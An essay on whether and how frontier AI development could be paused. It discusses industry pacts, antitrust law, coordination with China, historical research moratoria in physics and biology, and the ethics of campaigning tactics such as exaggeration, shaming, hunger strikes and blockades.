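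On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". In Basu's summary, the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the pact but told reporters it was only "a start".

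The leaders spoke again on 30 November, after eleven weeks without a new law. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman and Greg Brockman now want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and want laboratories to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

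The companies have therefore made some effort to seek an agreement, more than most industries would. But a company that says it would stop if others did should also say what would count as others stopping. Altman and Brockman's thresholds could define this if someone specified how to measure them.

### Antitrust law

An agreement between the companies may also be illegal. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, that this coordination began to take shape with the employees' statement in July, and that it will make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

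The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or even for an exemption. The obvious weakness in their case, on the reported facts, is that public agreement with an essay is not a contract, and nobody had said how much slower to go. American courts usually want evidence that rivals made an agreement, beyond similar statements or actions.

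If the companies do make such an agreement, it may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price because it believed low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court said the engineers could not decide for themselves that competition was too dangerous, and reasoned that exempting hazardous goods and services from the law would amount to repealing it.

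Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and wanted the government to help the laboratories talk to one another, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Both may be partly right, because companies can usually publish test results and admit evaluators without a waiver, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree not to train larger models before a certain date.

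Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude against competitors. His fear is reasonable, since executives who meet to discuss training schedules can easily discuss prices too. But Congress has already addressed this problem in the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors make certain agreements under government supervision, with protection from antitrust law. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI could specify what the companies may discuss and require an official to attend their meetings.

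A law that limited every developer directly would need no antitrust exemption. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to involve the government, not to give up on an agreement. It does not excuse a company that would be doing wrong by continuing alone.

### The appeal to China

Even a perfect American agreement would leave China free to continue. Amodei told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that people who said China would jump ahead if America slowed down were "absolutely correct". In September he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

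This limit is a problem for Amodei's own plan. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies will catch up after a year, in which the Americans will have made six months' progress. However the Americans spread out the slowdown, a six-month lead gives them six extra months. Amodei wants a year or two, so if the lead is only a matter of months, coordination among democracies won't give him enough time and he also needs a deal with China.

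*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces researchers, so the country with more of it can run more experiments at once and catch up if it falls behind. An American slowdown would probably also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from American ones, as DeepSeek's quick match for OpenAI's first reasoning model suggests.

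Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its chips while America couldn't. If four American companies had equal shares of the nine-to-one advantage, each would have only a little over twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed. And a pacing rule that capped the size of training runs would stop the American companies from using much of their extra computing power for the largest runs. A moderate slowdown looks manageable, but these figures don't show that America could safely stop for years while China continued.

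China's intentions are less certain than the appeal to China assumes. Berkowitz wrote on 13 September that nobody in China was having the second thoughts that American executives were having. Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), he said there that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

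Neither measure slows any training run, and Xi's remark commits him to very little. But a Chinese official could read Trump's statements and conclude that China can't slow down because America won't. Both governments could sincerely misjudge each other, as players in the middle row of the game can. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks. Joseph Rotblat's colleagues kept building the bomb after learning that Germany was no longer in the race, so a government that uses a rival's progress as its excuse for continuing has a duty to keep checking that progress.

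The terms of any deal would matter as much as the willingness to talk. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In the game, at risks of 30% and 50%, China could expect 0.70 by racing while America paused, so it would race if a joint pause preserved America's lead and was worth only 0.60 to China. America would then race too, and each would expect 0.375. America would do far better by giving up some of its advantage, so that the pause was worth 0.72 to China and 0.78 to America.

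Salib thinks America should also be ready to threaten throttling to bring China to a mutual deal. In the game, this could work by making racing alone less attractive to China. Amodei wants to seek China's cooperation while "holding the line on export controls", and the controls do put pressure on China while it is still racing. But if America would keep them in place whatever China agreed to, China couldn't get them lifted by signing a deal and would have one less reason to sign.

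## Pauses and bans in other sciences and technologies

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. These include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, recreational drugs and a good deal of medical research. She concludes that slowing a technology for the sake of "even probably-excessive caution is commonplace". People who doubt that America and China could agree to slow AI often add that nobody has ever held back a technology this valuable, which Grace thinks is wrong.

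Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

Grace's list shows that restraint is common, but not that it is wise. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If earlier trials had led to a vaccine that prevented even a tenth of the 12.5 million deaths over 25 years, the ban would have contributed to more than a million deaths. The real number may be much lower, since no strep A vaccine had been licensed even when she wrote, but the example is a reason to doubt that caution is always safe.

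Many of her examples also involve restrictions on using a technology rather than researching it. Engineers kept designing reactors during the decades when governments made them very hard to build. Attempts to restrict research itself are better precedents for a halt to capability research.

| Case | What people tried to stop | Who decided | Evidence of danger at the time | How long it lasted | Who went ahead |
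|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Publication | Physicists | Calculations and early experiments | A few weeks in 1939, then from mid-1940 until the end of the war | A French group in 1939 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments | Biologists | Mostly speculation | About seven months | Nobody, as far as anyone knows |
| More dangerous viruses, 2014–17 and since 2025 | US government funding | The White House | Laboratory accidents and, later, suspicions about covid | Three years, then from May 2025 onwards | Privately funded and foreign laboratories were free to |
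| Heritable human gene editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Governments and scientific bodies | Unintended changes to DNA | No end date in most countries | He Jiankui in 2018 |
| Solar geoengineering | Outdoor experiments and use | Harvard, in the best-known case | Climate models and political fears | Harvard cancelled its experiment for good in 2024 | A small company, and later British researchers |
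| Mirror bacteria, since December 2024 | Making the organism | Biologists, then some funders | Theory and experiments on molecules | Still in force | Nobody, as far as anyone knows |

### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, warning that a bomb might be possible if splitting atoms released neutrons, which could split more atoms.

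Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the plan failed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard with "Nuts!". He later agreed to delay publication if most of his colleagues wanted to, but by then Joliot's group had reported that fission released neutrons. Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a better plan. Journals would record the date of each paper to protect its author's claim to the discovery, but would not print the paper. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed, although Bohr doubted that a fission bomb would work.

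Joliot refused. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and feared that his group would lose credit and funding to anyone who broke the agreement. He also believed the Americans had already published, because a news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had made his discovery first. On 22 April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research.

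The second attempt succeeded in June 1940, as the German army was overrunning France, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded the editors of American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. Fermi had already agreed, reluctantly, to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

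Szilard's first plan failed partly because Joliot misjudged what the Americans were doing, and a similar mistake could ruin a joint pause in AI. The later plan succeeded, but it did not slow the physicists who took part. They continued their research in secret, and five years later they had built a bomb for the United States. This makes the plan a poor precedent for halting AI research, though it is a precedent for keeping algorithms from a rival, which AI companies already do for commercial reasons.

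### Recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists could join genes from different species and copy them in bacteria. Some feared that researchers might accidentally make harmless bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce toxins or cause cancer. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July that year, a group led by Paul Berg, who had made one of the first such combined molecules, asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until they could be discussed at an international meeting. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the letter led to the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it despite many protests.

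In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, along with lawyers and journalists. They had little data, and some prominent participants wanted no restrictions at all. The majority decided that the work could resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and similar bodies elsewhere then wrote. The guidelines required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier.

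Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reports that scientists have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments since the moratorium without any documented harm to public health. The people who had said there was no danger were right, and the pause turned out to be unnecessary. That doesn't show it was a mistake, because nobody could have known this in 1974, and waiting seven months to find out more was a small sacrifice compared with a possible epidemic. But anyone who cites Asilomar in favour of an AI pause should remember that the experts who raised the alarm were sincere and still turned out to be wrong.

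Berg thinks the scientists won the public's trust because they raised the alarm themselves, when they had every reason to want to be left alone. The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" can make the same claim. But critics complained that the scientists were setting policy on a matter that concerned everyone, and some of the public wanted a say. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who listened to experts for months and recommended allowing the work with extra precautions. The council accepted their advice in February 1977. The panel is one of the few examples of ordinary people deciding whether to accept a risk from nearby research.

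The Asilomar meeting also left out biological weapons. The Soviet Union was then setting up a large secret programme to develop them through genetic engineering, even though it had signed the treaty banning them. Outsiders learned the programme's scale only after one of its directors defected in 1989. So the moratorium may have held among scientists who published their work, while a government secretly ignored its purpose.

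### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2012 two groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu pass between ferrets through the air. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that flu researchers then halted such work for about a year.

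On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at its own laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked other researchers to pause such work. Officials could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, who directed NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that ten of them had received exemptions.

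The government expected to finish its review in under a year, but took more than three. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes the rules that replaced the pause on 19 December 2017. Reviewers would judge each proposal by eight criteria, including that no safer experiment could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that researchers could always satisfy this criterion by choosing a narrow enough question. For example, only the dangerous experiment can show whether one particular strain could easily evolve to infect ferrets through the air. AI developers could exploit a similar rule, since the only sure way to find out what a larger model can do is to train it.

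People also disagreed about what the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance proposed combining parts of bat coronaviruses with the MERS virus. NIH staff asked an internal committee whether the pause covered this work, and decided that it didn't. The answer depended on what researchers could reasonably expect the new viruses to do, which they hoped to learn from the experiments.

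In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for gain-of-function research. He implied that such research might have caused the covid pandemic, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025), but scientists still disagree about whether it did. His officials had 120 days to write a new policy but took 441. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline.

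The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work. It covers an experiment on any biological agent if the experiment could have one of seven results, such as helping the agent spread or evade a vaccine, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". A researcher who fails to report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded research remains legal, because banning it would require a new law.

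A definition this broad covers a good deal of ordinary medical research. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, about half of the 40 projects officials paused in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thought the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes an officer of the American microbiologists' society who would rather pay for safer laboratories than risk prohibiting research that could prevent illness. The 2014 rule was so narrow that disputed coronavirus work fell outside it, but the 2026 rule is broad enough to stop work that hardly anyone worries about. Anyone drafting a limit on AI research will also have to choose how broad to make it.

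Under the policy, a scientist may still use federal money for computer work, including designing a more dangerous virus, provided she doesn't propose to make the virus and no banned foreign partner is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will only monitor the use of AI in such research. Separating design from production makes sense for viruses, because a design can't infect anyone, but it is much less useful for AI, where a developer's computation produces the dangerous system itself.

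### Editing embryos

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to the child's own children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos, as long as nobody implanted them.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. The experiment was reckless and unnecessary. Doctors already had a safe way to stop the father's infection from reaching an embryo, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects people. Several American scientists had known about He's plans and had not alerted the authorities. A third edited child was born in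 2019, and that December a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two of the inventors of the editing technique, called for a global moratorium on gene-edited babies. They proposed that each country promise not to allow gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide for itself, with public notice and debate. No treaty followed, but a survey in 2020 found that 75 countries already prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos. When the biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too, the Russian health ministry called it premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

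The restraint has therefore lasted for years without an international inspectorate, and one man's defiance did not start a race. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification even though it might make them more competitive. But the restraint may be weakening as companies become interested. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, said it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing. It promised not to start a pregnancy unless research showed this was safe. Earlier that year, organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies had called for a ten-year moratorium.

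### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth, most simply by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Harvard researchers planned to release less than two kilograms of chalk-like dust from a balloon, far too little to change the climate or hurt anybody, and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and an advisory committee recommended suspending the flight. Harvard cancelled the whole project in March 2024.

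Critics objected to what the experiment might lead to. They feared a promising result would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, and that no institution could fairly decide how much to cool a planet everybody shares. In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and more than 60 other academics had proposed an international non-use agreement. Governments would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or deploy it. Climate research, including computer models, could continue.

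Opposition to solar geoengineering experiments is the closest precedent for restricting small AI experiments that are harmless in themselves but might lead to superintelligence. It is a weak precedent, because opponents stopped the project most open to outside scrutiny while others carried on. Campaigns that stop only the researchers who consult the public may leave the subject to less open groups. In 2022 a small American company, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide over Mexico without asking permission, and Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research that included small outdoor tests, and an Israeli-American company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particles. There is still no non-use agreement.

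### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. No such organism exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but biologists may eventually be able to build one.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect it, and most antibiotics wouldn't work on it. If it escaped, it might spread through soil and oceans and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant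 and animal species, including humans. Designing it to depend on an artificial nutrient would not be enough, because someone else could remove that safeguard, much as people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded AI model.

Some of the 38 scientists who signed had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first been sceptical of the danger. They thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They wanted funders and governments to stop any research aimed at making the organism, its complete genome or a full set of its proteins. Research on individual mirror molecules could continue, since these are not alive and may make longer-lasting drugs.

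The response to the warning about mirror bacteria was quick, although the bacteria do not yet exist. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who issued the warning believe nobody is now trying to make them. ECOticias reports that two American funders have refused to support such work and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. The 2026 American policy classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous research and bars federal funding for it. No country has yet passed a law against it, and some of the scientists behind the warning argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint won't stop a determined person once the technology is ready.

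People now disagree mostly about earlier steps. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists would forbid making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make useful drugs more cheaply, but it would be a large step towards a living mirror cell. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes researchers who think a broad moratorium on early work is premature and could deprive patients of treatments.

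This case is the closest to the argument about superintelligence. In both, the feared harm is worldwide and irreversible, the evidence is largely theoretical, and some of those who raised the alarm had wanted to do the work themselves. The case shows that an argument can sometimes persuade scientists to give up work they wanted to do before anyone has been hurt. But Adamala and colleagues could say that mirror bacteria would bring few benefits and that chemists could make the useful molecules in other ways, an advantage that critics of AI lack.

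### How common restraint is

These cases support Grace's claim that restraint is neither radical nor unheard of. Researchers gave up or postponed experiments in most of them, usually without a treaty, and open defiance was rare. The cases also confirm her point that coordination can work through funding, reputation and professional norms.

However, a list of technologies that people restrained can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. The hydrogen bomb is an important one. In October 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the American government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Some of them thought it might be a weapon of genocide. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and both countries had hydrogen bombs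 by the end of 1955.

The successes also involved fairly small sacrifices. Biologists in 1974 gave up only a few kinds of experiment, and parents who fear passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead of editing them. None of the six cases required a large, profitable industry to stop its main work. Nuclear power comes closer, but countries that closed reactors could burn gas or build wind farms.

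Grace answers that if superintelligence would probably kill whoever built it, it has no value to its builders, so they don't need a treaty to stop them from building it. She adds that the builders may be wrong about the danger, or may care more about success now than about harm later. Each new model is also usually only a little better than the last, and most are profitable and do no great harm. Developers could therefore agree that the final step would be disastrous and still take every step before it, because nobody knows which step is final.

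### Why AI is harder to pause

The most obvious difference between AI and these earlier cases is commercial value. Berg doubted in 2004 that another Asilomar could settle disputes in which people had strong economic interests. Stanford did apply for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium, but investors could then only hope for profits. AI companies already have billions of dollars in sales and have spent heavily on chips that lose value while idle. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about 2,700 times as much as Preventive has raised for embryo editing.

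Military interest also makes a pause harder. Physicists kept fission research secret only once they thought of themselves as at war, and the secrecy then served the war effort. The 2014 virus pause had an exemption for national security, and the 2026 policy offers faster review for research critical to national security. A similar exemption for AI might let the most dangerous projects continue. By contrast, armed forces have little use for mirror bacteria, which would infect their own side, and no near-term use for edited babies.

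A pause on frontier AI would need to bind fewer organisations than people often assume. Hundreds of laboratories could have done recombinant DNA experiments, and thousands of fertility clinics could learn to edit embryos, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, and most of them are in two countries. This advantage will shrink as algorithms improve.

Large AI training runs are also easier to detect, and therefore to police, than biological research. He Jiankui hid his experiment in an ordinary hospital, and the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme, but a company can't easily hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. However, an inspector who sees the building from outside can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A new algorithm may need no large building at all, so AI research as a whole is no easier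 to police than biology.

A clear line is harder to draw for AI than for embryo editing. A doctor knows when she has implanted an edited embryo, and testing the child can prove it in court. Developers may not know that a model is dangerous until they have trained and tested it. The number of operations in a training run is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Gain-of-function research has the same problem. The American government has taken more than a decade to write rules for it, and even the people who asked for those rules are not satisfied with them.

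### What bears on whether a pause is right

Some of these differences only make a pause harder to achieve. Companies that would lose money have a reason to resist, but shareholders have no right to profits from endangering other people. The research also doesn't become more acceptable because many people can do it or because it is easy to hide. These facts can still affect what governments should do, since a ban that only careful developers obeyed might increase the danger, and one that required constant surveillance might restrict freedom too much.

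The benefits that a pause would delay matter because patients have a moral claim that investors don't. If superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths at once, about 36 million people would die during a seven-month delay, the length of the recombinant DNA moratorium. The delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. Biologists in 1974 gave up nothing on that scale, so their example can't show that an AI pause would sacrifice little. It also matters whether the benefits can be obtained another way, as they can with mirror bacteria but perhaps not with the largest benefits of AI.

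Military interest in a technology can be a reason for one side not to stop alone, but it is not a reason against a verified halt by both sides. It may even be a reason for such a halt, because two armies in a race are less likely to wait for safety tests.

The lack of a clear line makes a pause harder to enforce and to justify. People should know whether their work is legal before they start it. A broad rule would stop some harmless research, just as the American rules stopped work on tuberculosis, and patients who might have benefited from that research would have a fair complaint. Legislators can reduce the problem by limiting only very large training runs, but they would then miss some dangerous research.

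## The ethics of campaigning against building AI

Biologists paused their own experiments in 1974 largely by persuading one another. Most people who campaign against AI research don't do any themselves, so they have to persuade, embarrass or force other people to stop. Their methods can be unethical even if they are right that the research is wrong.

In the table below, the means of stopping it become roughly more coercive towards the bottom.

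| Means | How it puts pressure on a developer | What even a sympathiser might object to |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Gives reasons, which the developer is free to reject | The reasons may be exaggerated or insincere |
| Petition | Shows how many people agree | Signatories may want different things |
| Boycott | Takes away income | Customers lose a useful product and the company may not notice |
| Public shaming | Takes away reputation and friends | The accused gets no hearing |
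| Hunger strike | Makes the developer feel responsible for the striker's health | The striker may suffer permanent harm |
| Blockade | Keeps people from their work | A few protesters overrule everyone else |
| Legal prohibition | Threatens fines or prison | The law may be mistaken and hard to repeal |
| Force | Destroys property or kills people | Nobody can undo it |

More coercive methods are not always worse. A law against large training runs coerces far more people than protesters who chain one company's door shut, but a legislature has authority that protesters lack, and voters can replace the legislators. A campaigner who lies to a crowd wrongs everyone who believes her, even though she coerces nobody.

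### Exaggeration and borrowed complaints

Campaigners have practical reasons to shade the truth. Voters have little patience for probabilities, their opponents exaggerate too, and everyone's life may be at stake. In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that scientists who wanted public support felt pressure to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts. He said each of them had to balance being effective against being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Opponents of climate policy quoted the passage against him for decades, often without the last sentence.

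Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they believe it, so they are being honest even if they are wrong. A campaigner who puts the risk at 10% and repeats the title as her own view is lying. She has no need to lie, since a 10% chance of killing everyone is already a powerful reason to stop.

Exaggeration also makes true warnings less useful. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. An honest expert would warn her 90% of the time if AI were that dangerous and 30% of the time if it weren't, so his warning should raise her estimate to 25%. A warning from a campaigner who would warn her 90% of the time either way should not change her estimate. If half of those who might warn her are like the expert and half are like the campaigner, and she can't tell them apart, a warning should raise her estimate only to about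 14%, even when it comes from an honest expert.

Campaigners who lead with popular complaints, such as lost jobs, are harder to judge because they often mean what they say. A speaker who worries about both jobs and extinction may reasonably start with whichever her audience cares about. But a speaker who doesn't share the complaint she raises is deceiving her audience. For example, a campaigner who fears extinction might tell a town that a new data centre will drain its river, though she thinks it will use very little water. The company then installs a cooling system that recycles its water, the town drops its opposition, and the training run goes ahead. The townspeople will rightly feel that she used them.

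Campaigners who lied to win support for a pause would be deceiving the people they want to protect. That is harder to excuse than lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, which most people would forgive. Campaigners also complain that developers gamble with people's lives without asking them, but a public deceived into supporting a pause hasn't really agreed to it either.

A precise and honest demand can also attract support. In July 2026 protesters marched from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's, asking the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined them, and writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. He is only one marcher, but his account gives campaigners some reason to think the public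 can follow a conditional demand.

### Arguments that would have stopped the loom

Some supporters of a slowdown are uneasy that many arguments on their own side would also have condemned most earlier technology. People complain that AI takes jobs, copies artists' work, spreads falsehoods and spoils romance. Printing put scribes out of work and spread manuals for hunting witches. A campaigner who wouldn't have banned the printing press over those harms can't consistently demand a ban on AI over similar ones.

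In an interview for *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, points out that the Luddites did not oppose technology as such. These English textile workers of the early nineteenth century objected to machines that employers introduced without regard for the workers, and became violent after nobody listened. Their complaint was a good reason to help weavers, but not to do without cheap cloth forever. An illustrator who has lost her income to AI may likewise deserve compensation or a share of the profits, which are milder demands than a halt to building AI.

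The argument that AI could cause human extinction differs from objections to earlier machines such as the loom, which nobody had grounds to think might kill everyone. However, campaigners who rely on this argument should be careful about adding weaker complaints to attract more people. If they win a pause by talking about jobs, their supporters may be satisfied with a retraining scheme and let the research resume.

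### Blaming the people who do the work

Biologists who might want to edit babies know that many of their colleagues would despise them for it, and this has probably restrained them as much as the law has. People who want to stigmatise AI researchers, such as Geoffrey Miller, hope for a similar effect.

Campaigners can fairly criticize researchers who disagree with them in good faith. They can tell an engineer that her work endangers people, because whether it does so doesn't depend on what she believes. Calling her a monster is a claim about her character, and it is unfair if she has studied the arguments and honestly rejected them. It is fairer to blame someone who refuses to read them, or who accepts that the danger is real and stays for the money. A protester outside the office usually can't tell which of these people is walking past. Stigma also has no fixed duration, and the people it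 affects have no way to appeal.

Shaming AI researchers into quitting works best on those with a conscience. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom would object to a reckless release. A campaign shames 30% of the objectors into leaving, but only 5% of the others. The company keeps 140 objectors and 760 others, so the objectors' share falls from 20% to under 16%. If it fills the 100 vacancies with people who don't mind the stigma, the share falls to 14%. The campaign slows the company for a few months, but the loss of objectors makes it less careful for longer than that.

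This would be bad if the objectors had been preventing reckless releases. If they had only been making the company look respectable, their departure would do less harm, and those who publicly explained why they had left might do some good. Campaigners can limit the damage by criticising capability work specifically and by welcoming people who transfer to safety research or speak out, since employees are unlikely to share their doubts with people who will treat those doubts as an admission of serious wrongdoing.

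### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, describes him sitting alone beside a chalkboard on which was written a demand that the company stop the race to general intelligence. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he took vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second strike outside Google DeepMind in London. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked its managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race.

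A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* argued that a hunger strike can work by attracting attention or by coercing its target. The commenter thought this one clearly couldn't coerce Anthropic and was very unlikely to attract attention beyond people who already agreed, so it looked more like self-harm than protest. Trazzi later answered his critics with a documentary. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he points to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and to support from employees inside DeepMind. The strikes attracted attention, but neither company stopped developing AI.

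The hunger strikers couldn't coerce anyone, which counts in their favour. In 1932 Mohandas Gandhi fasted against a plan to give India's Dalits, then called untouchables, separate elections. The Dalits' leader, B. R. Ambedkar, gave up the plan under enormous pressure, partly because other Indians might have taken revenge on Dalits if Gandhi had died. Anthropic's managers faced no such pressure and could ignore Reichstadter. The main moral objection to his strike is that it endangered his own health. An adult may generally choose to take that risk, though friends would be right to try to talk him out of it.

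### The chain on OpenAI's door

Unlike hunger strikes, blockades are usually illegal. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Rawls thought that people who engage in it should normally try legal appeals first, and should accept the legal consequences.

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the officers cited them.

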